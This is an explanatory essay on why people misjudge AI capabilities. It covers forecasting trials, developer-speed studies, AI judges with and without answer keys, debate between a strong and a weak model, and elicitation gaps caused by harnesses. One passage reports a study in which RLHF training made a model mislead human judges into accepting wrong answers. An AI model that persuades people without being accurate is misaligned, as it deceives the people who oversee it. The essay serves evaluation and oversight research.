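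The trial's records show that in the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than those without it, but asked for the right ones about as often. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert would have noticed such mistakes, but a novice may not know enough to reject a wrong answer or ask a better question.

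Many participants also used the models in ways that the VCT does not measure. Although 221 of the 322 VCT questions include an image, 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to handle cells better than text does. Participants who exchanged more text with the models were no more successful at growing cells.

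The trial could therefore have missed some ability that more skilled users would have brought out of the models. It measured what these novices achieved with these models after four hours of training in using them. A forecaster who expected 27% was wrong about that result, but not necessarily about the models' abilities.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it was helping. The group without AI, who had not used it for this work, were more optimistic about it.

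After learning the results, most forecasters lowered their expectations. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models and 11% for a repeat in 2030. They may have overcorrected, since models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

### Generalising from one answer to others

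People rarely have a controlled trial to learn from. They usually try a model on a few questions and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern behind these guesses the human generalization function. They write it as:

*b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*)

This is how strongly, from 0 to 1, a person who has seen how model *f* answered question *x*′ believes it will answer another question, *x*, correctly.

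The researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person a model's answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates.

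Wrong answers influenced people's expectations more than right ones. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds, and applied it to 10,000 new pairs. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to an easy question about colours had little effect on what people expected in chemistry, but a wrong answer made them doubt that the AI could do chemistry.

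If a person fails easy questions, it is sensible to expect them to fail hard ones, because they usually do. Language models can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one, so anyone who applies the same rule to them will miss abilities. People also made the opposite error of expecting too much. After seeing Llama 2 work out an economic quantity correctly, they became more confident that it could do a short piece of arithmetic, which it got wrong.

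The researchers then asked which kinds of models lead people astray. Let *y* be 1 if a model answers a question correctly and 0 if it does not, and let *b* be the person's belief that it will. Each belief earns a score of:

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

The number α is how much a wrong answer matters compared with a right one. Someone who weighs errors this way should use the model only when *b*, their confidence that it is right, is at least α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50% if α is 1 and 99% if α is 99.

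GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) but the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379), where the much weaker Alpaca scored 0.392. When the threshold is high, the score depends almost entirely on whether people expect the model's wrong answers. People see few mistakes from a model that is usually right, so they trust it on the questions it will get wrong.

The differences at the 99% threshold are small, the AI models are long out of date, and the beliefs came from the researchers' statistical model of people rather than from people who had used GPT-4. But people overestimated the most capable model when errors had serious consequences, which is the opposite of what we would expect from premise 5.

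A sample of a few questions can mislead evaluators even if they generalise carefully. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the company had given its model about 4,000 such problems, so it obtained results on roughly 9% of them. Someone who picked ten of the 4,000 at random would have had a 38% chance of seeing no result at all:

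(1 − 0.093)¹⁰ ≈ 0.38

That person could easily have concluded that the model was unable to do research mathematics.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

People also misjudge how much a model helps with work they know well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial between February and June 2025 in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually slowed them down by about 20%, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), an update on the research.

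These developers were competent in their field, but estimating a speed-up requires knowing how long the same task would have taken without AI, and people can't observe that when they do a task only once. Working with AI may also feel faster than it is, for example because waiting for a model takes less effort than typing.

Becker and colleagues started a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but concluded that its data were unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who expect the most help stay away, the measured speed-up will probably be too low. The researchers had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered, and they could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. The earlier finding of a slowdown therefore applies to early 2025,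 and the new data are not reliable enough to show whether developers still overestimate AI's help.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of refusals by giving everyone AI. In this pilot, participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program. The researchers randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This measures one model's advantage over another, so it cannot be compared with the 2025 slowdown, which was relative to working without AI.

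### What mathematicians expected

Mathematicians have mostly underestimated what AI models can do. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Few mathematicians had expected this so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), and some who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began to try them.

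The October 2026 release surprised mathematicians again. One of its papers proves part of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses within days. Tim Santens had considered the partial proof "complete science fiction", and Roman Sauer was stunned that the solutions to two very different problems used one of his favourite techniques. About six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models.

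Expertise in mathematics clearly did not keep people from underestimating AI. But people volunteered these reactions after the event, and nobody had asked them for a probability beforehand. The reactions also mix errors about when AI would gain an ability with errors about what it could already do. Someone who was right about the models of 2025 could still have been astonished by those of October 2026.

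Some people held a more specific belief that is easier to check. They thought AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. To refute a claim about every number of some kind, a mathematician needs only one number for which it fails, and a computer can search through many candidates. Proving the claim takes a general argument. If AI could do little except search, an evaluator would be right to expect few general proofs from it.

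*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been solved. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, about a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in OpenAI's release, where 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples.

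These shares do not directly measure how good AI is at each kind of problem. If only a few open problems can be settled by a counterexample, AI could solve most of those and still produce mainly general proofs. The comparison with human results partly addresses this, since humans worked on the same list. However, the problems they left unsolved may differ from the ones they solved. Even so, anyone who expected AI to produce little besides counterexamples failed to predict the ability that produced about four-fifths of its results.

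### Whether knowing the subject makes a difference

The argument behind premise 5 implies that people who know less about a subject should underestimate AI more. The opposite happened in the laboratory survey, where every group's forecasts were too high. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, gave the highest forecasts, and the superforecasters gave the lowest. In the VCT survey, both experts and generalists underestimated AI.

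Studies of ordinary users have found mixed results. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) asked people to judge whether someone was lying and showed them an AI model's assessment. The better people thought they were at this than the model, the further they departed from its scores (correlation 0.34). They also wrongly rejected the model's judgement when it was confident that someone was lying. People therefore missed an ability the model had, but this was associated with their confidence in their own skill, which may have little to do with how skilled they were.

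Users in another experiment trusted AI too much. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a small pilot study in which people could consult AI while solving increasingly difficult problems. On the first three problems, the share of AI users who believed their answer was right exceeded the share of correct answers by 9.5, 12.8 and 21.5 percentage points. The first gap means little because only 4.3% of participants consulted AI on that problem. The larger gap on the third problem suggests that people overtrust AI more when they are less able to check it.

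What people hear about a model beforehand can also affect how they rate it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people did three tasks with an AI model after reading a page that scored its abilities. The scores were too high for a third of the participants, too low for another third, and accurate for the rest. Participants' ratings reflected what they had been led to expect more than how the model performed.

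None of these studies measured how well each person could do a task and compared that with their estimate of a current model's ability at it. A direct test could ask virologists and laypeople to take the VCT and predict a model's score, then compare their predictions with the actual score. Without such a test, there is no good evidence that a lack of domain competence leads people to underestimate AI. Models passed a written test and solved famous problems sooner than the experts in these studies predicted, but the experts overestimated what people would achieve with a model's help.

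## Recognising a correct answer one could not produce

An evaluator who underestimated a model can still correct the mistake after seeing its answers, provided they can recognise a right answer. If Premise 1 is true, they can't recognise one they couldn't have produced, because judging an answer takes the knowledge needed to produce it. Premise 4 is that evaluations rely on such judgements. Both premises are false for some kinds of answer. For the rest, researchers have measured how often judges go wrong, mostly with AI models as the judges.

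### Checks that take less knowledge than the task

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 1,000,009 takes a long time by hand, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 293 × 3,413 is right. Many logic puzzles are also easier to check than to solve. In a type called 3SAT, the solver has to set switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 8 is off, or switch 15 is on". With 50 switches there are about a quadrillion possible settings, but checking one only means reading down the list. However, if a model reports that no setting satisfies the list, nobody knows a quick way to confirm this for every such puzzle.

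In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps AI judges. They gave 37 models nine kinds of problem and had models mark solutions without an answer key. Sudoku, 3SAT and school-level mathematics were easier to mark, relative to how hard they were to solve, than questions about science, social science or everyday facts. Someone who doesn't know which enzyme a drug blocks can check an answer that names one only by looking it up. Lu and colleagues conclude that checking answers to such questions takes essentially the same knowledge as answering them. Premise 1 is therefore roughly true of factual recall but false of many puzzles.

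Matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third, can be checked with far less work than repeating it, though Lu and colleagues include it among tasks with no shortcut for checking. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that multiplying the grids by a random list of numbers will probably expose a wrong result, and that doing this several times makes a missed error very unlikely. A judge who doesn't know this method has to redo the multiplication, so how easily an evaluator can check an answer depends partly on what they know about checking.

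Evaluators can check a program by running it, even if they could not have written it. But they have to choose the inputs, and a program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried.

Evaluators can also mark answers they don't understand if they already know the correct ones. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a model on photographs of the retina. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time, although eye doctors knew of no difference to look for. In 2022 Gichoya and colleagues reported a similar result for patients' self-reported race. Their models scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but clinical experts could not see race in the images.

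These researchers could check the models' predictions against patients' records without seeing what the models had detected. But they needed some expertise to interpret the scores. If the groups differed in body weight, for example, a model might have relied on that. Gichoya and colleagues tested this possibility and found that body mass index alone predicted race with a score of only 0.55.

Computer programs can also check some proofs. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, found by AI, about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The proof shows that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in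 November.

The committee did not have to vouch for each step. But the computer confirms only that the proof establishes a particular formal statement, and people have to judge whether that statement means what they think it means. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, asks for a "non-trivial" theory. A theory in which nothing interacts would be much easier to construct, and a proof checker would also accept a correct proof about it.

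Experts must also judge how much of the original problem a proof settles. The Yang–Mills proof covers half of the prize problem, and the other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. The committee's *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross et al., 2026) also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof, a fault that a proof checker cannot detect. These judgements require knowledge of the field, but much less than finding the proof did.

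### What an unreliable judge does to a score

Most essays, research proposals and long explanations have no such check, so a person or an AI model has to judge them. Suppose that a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly. The judge accepts some of these right answers, in proportion to the true positive rate (TPR). The remaining answers, a share of 1 − *a*, are wrong. The judge rejects some of them, in proportion to the true negative rate (TNR), and accepts the rest. The model's score *s* is the share of all its answers that the judge accepts:

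*s* = *a* · TPR + (1 − *a*)(1 − TNR)

The table shows what happens to three models when the judge has a TPR of 0.7 and a TNR of 0.6.

| True accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 36% | 43% |
| 60% | 42% | 16% | 58% |
| 90% | 63% | 4% | 67% |

This judge over-credits the weakest model by 33 percentage points and under-credits the strongest by 23, despite treating all three alike. A strong model gives many right answers for the judge to reject by mistake, and a weak one gives many wrong answers for the judge to accept by mistake. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true accuracy is:

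*a* = (1 − TNR) / [(1 − TPR) + (1 − TNR)]

Here that is 0.4/0.7, or about 57%. Models above that level score too low and models below it score too high.

Rearranging the first formula shows how well the scores separate strong models from weak ones:

*s* = (1 − TNR) + (TPR + TNR − 1)*a*

In the example, TPR + TNR − 1 is 0.3, so the strongest model's 30-point lead over the middle one shrinks to nine points. If TPR and TNR add up to 1, every model gets the same score and the evaluator learns nothing about their accuracy. This happens if the judge accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin. If they add up to less than 1, better models get lower scores.

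An evaluator who knows both rates can work backwards from the score to the true accuracy:

*a* = (*s* + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

A score of 67% gives 0.27/0.3, or 90%, as it should. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. But the correction magnifies other errors, so an uncertainty of three points in the score becomes ten points in the corrected accuracy. The evaluator also has to know the rates for the model they are testing, which requires finding the correct answers to at least a sample of the questions.

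At these rates, the judge gives strong models too little credit, as premise 5 predicts. But the formula gives this result only if the judge marks every model's answers equally accurately, and experiments show that AI judges do not.

### AI judges without an answer key

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, gave 15 language models 4,444 questions in mathematics, academic knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each question had a known answer, and each model attempted it 64 times. The researchers measured a question's difficulty by the models' average success rate on it. Then they had the same 15 models mark a sample of the answers as correct or incorrect, without showing them the known answers.

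The judges accepted fewer of the right answers as questions got harder, so their TPR fell, but their TNR showed no consistent trend. From the judges' reasoning, Zhou and colleagues suggest that they often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were marking. Their own answer is more likely to be wrong on a hard question, which leads them to reject a right one. The imaginary grader who would give a perfect logic test only 13 marks out of 20 makes the same mistake.

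Stronger models' errors were harder to catch. On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which gave the judge a reason to reject the answer, whereas strong models might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake. A model's strength had less effect on how often judges accepted its right answers. Most judges accepted more than 70% of right answers from any model, and somewhat more from strong ones.

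The effect on scores can be large. The next table uses these two TNRs, together with invented figures for accuracy and TPR.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| **True accuracy** | 40% | 80% |
| **TPR** | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| **TNR** | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| **Score** | 53% | 93% |
| **Share of accepted answers that are right** | 64% | 82% |

The judge now over-credits both models by about 13 points. At the rates for the stronger model, it would under-credit a model only if that model was right more than 94% of the time. This contradicts premise 5, because the judge's main failure with a strong model is accepting the model's mistakes.

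The last row shows how useful the judge would be as a filter. Discarding the answers it rejects would raise the weaker model's accuracy from 40% to 64%, but the stronger model's only from 80% to 82%. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern. On one set of fairly easy mathematics questions, filtering by GPT-4o reduced the gap between a smaller and a larger version of Gemma 2 from 10.3 points to 2.5. Filtering helped the strongest models much less.

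A judge's own ability at the task mattered too. Zhou and colleagues scored judges by averaging their true positive rate (the share of correct answers they accepted) and true negative rate (the share of wrong answers they rejected), so a judge who guesses scores 0.5. On questions of medium difficulty, the score rose steadily with the share of questions the judge could answer itself, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics questions the score levelled off at about 0.65, and on hard knowledge questions it was hardly any higher for judges who could answer more of the questions.

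The steady rise fits premise 1, although general ability could also explain it. The levelling off is harder to interpret. The models answered the hard questions correctly only 10–30% of the time on average, so even a judge with a good overall record may have been unable to answer most of them. An earlier study by Krumdick and colleagues, which Zhou and colleagues cite, found that a judge's marking changed significantly between questions it could answer and questions it could not. This supports premise 1 more directly, because it links marking to whether the judge could answer each question.

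However, an evaluator that can answer a question may still mark other answers to it poorly. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) reports that language models were often less accurate at checking solutions than at solving the same tasks, which included multiple-choice questions and programming. They also accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and overlooked small errors in nearly correct solutions.

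This is surprising for multiple-choice questions, because a judge could answer the question first and accept only answers that match its own. It would then mark correctly whenever its own answer was right, so it would mark at least as accurately as it solves. Judges who do worse than this are failing to use knowledge they have, perhaps because they follow a plausible solution's reasoning instead of working out their own. Explicit marking criteria improved the judges' accuracy.

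Lu and colleagues found that AI judges were more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. The effect was strongest when a model judged its own answers or those of closely related models. As models became better at solving problems, they became less useful for judging their own answers but more useful for judging those of unrelated models.

The same cause may explain some of the fall from 68% to 17%, since the judge and the stronger model both belong to the Qwen series and the weaker model does not. It is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because Zhou and colleagues saw the decline with nearly all their judges. Still, an evaluator who uses an older model to grade its successor's answers risks accepting errors that the two models share.

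### Judges with an answer key

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* that marking can be too hard for a weak judge even with an answer key, when it only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. They revised Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems, and removed 247 that were unsuitable for automatic marking. Five models then answered the remaining 4,181, and two AI judges marked the answers using the key. The judges were Omni-Judge, an inexpensive model that the original benchmark's creators had trained for the purpose, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

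| Model | Score from GPT-5 mini | Score from Omni-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% |

The model that GPT-5 mini scored highest came third when Omni-Judge was the judge. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but scored Kimi K2 Thinking almost four points higher. If a judge's true positive rate and true negative rate were the same for every model and added up to more than 1, the judge would compress the scores but keep the models in the right order. At least one of these judges must therefore have marked some models' answers less accurately than others'.

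The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians with doctoral-level training examined 100 of these and set aside cases where the benchmark was at fault. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases, usually because it failed to recognise that two expressions were equal. In one case, the answer key gave the height of a cone as 1/2 + √93/6, and Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's equivalent answer of (3 + √93)/6.

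The 96.4% figure covers only answers on which the two judges disagreed. They agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers, so if the sample is typical, Omni-Judge was wrong in disagreements covering roughly 7% of all the answers. It may have made further errors on answers that both judges got wrong.

GPT-5's overall scores from the two judges nevertheless differed by only about one point. With 338 disagreements, this means Omni-Judge rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. Missed and over-credited answers nearly cancelled out, so an evaluator who looked only at the totals would have concluded that the two judges agreed.

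In 14 of the 100 disagreements, the mathematicians also found that the reference answer was wrong or incomplete, or that the problem was badly posed. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference answer lists four pairs, none with a number above 3. GPT-5 found infinitely many, including 9 and 2, which anyone can check: 9 × 2 − 1 is 17, and 9² + 2² is 85, which is 5 × 17. GPT-5 mini had instructions to trust the reference answer and marked GPT-5's answer wrong. Omni-Judge marked it right, but only because it misread the reference answer as agreeing with GPT-5's.

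The 14% probably overstates the error rate of the whole key, because the key is more likely to be wrong on answers where judges disagree. But if the key is wrong for a share *k* of the questions, a model that is always right can score at most 1 − *k*, and a model that repeats the key's mistakes can score higher. Errors in answer keys therefore hide ability mainly at the top of the scale, where models are most likely to be more accurate than the people who wrote the key.

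Both judges also failed to notice faulty questions. Of the problems that Ballon and colleagues had set aside, 61 had included a picture in the original contests. For 28 of these, GPT-5 correctly replied that it needed information from the missing picture. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

An answer key can also lead judges to over-credit a model. One problem asked for the smallest positive whole number that did not appear in any question at a particular contest in November 2023. GPT-5 answered 22, and the judge marked it correct. Nobody could work this out without seeing the contest papers, so the answer suggests that GPT-5's training data included them.

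### Judging research proposals

Some work has no agreed correct answer to grade against. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

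At first the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion among those who said they were strongly confident. To build the test, Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of the resulting 92 preferences.

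The best model, Fable 5, agreed with 60%. The others were between about 41% and the high 50s, and guessing would usually give between 40% and 60%. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points, and models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the research question, despite instructions not to.

Newer models have not closed the gap. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE…* (November 2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

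TASTE measures agreement with researchers, so a model with better judgement would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong. This probably doesn't explain the low scores. If the researchers' preferences were correct in 80% of the pairs, a perfect judge would score 80%. A perfect judge would score near 50% only if the researchers' preferences were no better than guesses. Their agreement with one another makes that unlikely, unless they share a bias.

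The researchers' verdicts were still hasty. They had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals on their own, or six minutes per proposal, and another hour to discuss them. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither the people nor the models enough resources to form a considered opinion.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures results instead of asking for opinions. It sets eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each participant, human or model, designs experiments and interprets the outcomes, while a separate AI model, the same for everyone, writes the code. A researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computing time counts as having twice the expert's experimental taste. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem for comparison. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models (95%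 range 1.15 to 4.37).

TASTE tests how well models choose between two written proposals, while TasteVal tests how well they run a series of experiments. The two also tested different models. Still, an evaluator who relied only on TASTE might conclude that AI models have poor research judgement and miss an ability that is clear from their experimental results. Sherburn did not have to recognise good taste to measure it, just as someone can measure a chess program's strength by counting its wins. This method works only where researchers can score the outcome, which is much harder for a proposal about the risks of future AI systems.

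### Helping a weak judge

A judge who cannot find the flaw in an answer may still recognise it when somebody points it out. Similarly, a group can adopt a solution that only one member found, if that member can demonstrate it. This idea is the basis of debate in AI research, where AI models argue before a weaker judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a form of debate with two speakers. A proposer answers a question and defends the answer. A critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model, the judge, then marks the answer correct or incorrect. For comparison, the judge also marked answers after hearing only the proposer, an arrangement known as consultancy.

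The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2, all with answers a computer can check. It measured marking by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. The table shows the results for five pairs of models. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done some checking of its own.

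| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone: debater, judge | Change with debate, in points | Judge checked: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
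| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges and made no significant difference to the other two. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only about one puzzle in eight, but it became much better at marking solutions once it had a critic's objections to check. This is further evidence against a strict version of premise 1.

Where debate helped, it mainly made judges less likely to accept wrong answers, the kind of error that strong models' answers tend to cause. The share of wrong answers judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected hardly changed.

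Elasky and colleagues describe a case in which a critic changed the judge's verdict. A program had to decide whether a tree, meaning a branching diagram, could have *n* points and a given total for the sizes of its branches. The program allowed totals that were too small. Without a critic, the judge tried the program on the sample inputs that came with the problem, found that it worked, and accepted it. The critic argued that the total can never be less than 2*n* − 1 and gave an example with three points and a total of three, where the minimum is five. The judge worked through the example and rejected the program, which required checking one small claim rather than solving the problem.

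In another case the judge ignored the critic's correct objection that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge included this case in a table of checks, but filled it in with a line of code that the program did not contain, and accepted the program with high confidence.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Neither condition held for the two pairs that did not benefit. The study covered only five pairs, and the successful ones had the more capable models, so it can't show that these conditions are the cause.

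The benefit also depended on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable gain, so a single critique may be enough.

Earlier studies also had mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, while Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none when the judge could see everything. Debaters who can see a hidden text can help the judge just by quoting it, so the first result does not show that the judge can follow an argument beyond its own ability.

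Even a good critic may not be enough if the gap in ability is large. In 2025, Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other arrangements and found that all four worked less well as the model being supervised grew stronger. An evaluator can test a critic on questions with known answers before relying on it, but this is hardest in the subjects where the evaluator most needs help.

### How far this applies to human judges

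These findings apply fairly directly to marking by AI models, although many of the judges were much weaker than current models. The largest open models Zhou and colleagues used had 72 billion parameters, and the judges in that study could not run code or look anything up.

Human judges, like AI judges, tend to give answers too much credit. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to mark each of a model's answers, and compared the results before and after the model underwent a common form of training that rewards answers people approve of. After the training, people accepted more of the wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming tasks. The cause was different from the one for AI judges, because the training had made the model more persuasive without making it more accurate or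 capable.

People also benefit from debate, at least when they lack information. In Khan and colleagues' study, people who could not see the text answered 60% of questions about it correctly without help and 88% after reading a debate. In other experiments, AI-written criticism helped people notice flaws in summaries and programs, although the AI sometimes described problems that did not exist.

Some of these results probably don't carry over to human evaluators. Any mathematician would see that Omni-Judge's two expressions for the height of a cone are equal. People are also less likely than a related AI model to share the errors of the model they are marking, so they may catch some that an AI judge would miss. But people read slowly and get tired, so a long, consistent argument with one early mistake may be even harder for them to check.

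The AI judges in the experiments also had to give a verdict on every answer. A human evaluator can decline to give one, spend a week on the question or ask a colleague, but only if they realise they need to. Researchers could test how human evaluators do under realistic conditions by repeating Zhou and colleagues' design with people of different skill levels, answers from models weaker and stronger than those people, and the option to say "I can't tell".

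## Getting a model to show what it can do

An evaluator can mark every answer correctly and still miss an ability, because the marks cover only what the model did in that test. A perfect judge gives the model a score of *a*, the share of questions it answered correctly. But *a* depends on the set-up, and the same model may do much better in another one. The elicitation gap is:

gap = *a* in the best set-up known − *a* in the set-up tested

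Someone may yet find a better set-up, so a measured gap may be smaller than the real one.

Evaluators can miss an ability because of the prompt, the reasoning time, the tools, or the software that connects the model to the task. They can also miss it because nobody fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on examples of the task. Evaluators who know the subject may still not know how to run the model well, or may lack the time, money or access to do so. The argument from metacognition is that evaluators miss abilities because they don't know the subject, so a missed ability supports it only if that was the cause.

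### A set-up that erased the model's reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small two-dimensional games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and how to win. A computer records every move and compares the total with the number people needed, so nobody has to judge the play.

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, although it had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped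 the oldest part.

OpenAI reran the public games with a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found an even larger gap. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it compares the standard harness with an adapted one that keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

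| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapted: score | Adapted: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The gap remained with the next version. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

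To close this gap, the OpenAI researchers needed to know how OpenAI had trained the model to keep track of long tasks. They didn't have to solve any of the games, so ignorance of the games did not cause the gap. Nor did a lack of money, because the adapted runs were cheaper at every level of effort. ARC Prize had deliberately chosen its plain harness so that every company's model would face the same conditions. That works well for comparing models but poorly for finding out the most that one of them can do.

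Mixing the two set-ups can also distort comparisons over time. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, a rise of 92 points. On the standard harness, GPT-6 scored 62.7%, so about 37 of those points came from the change of harness.

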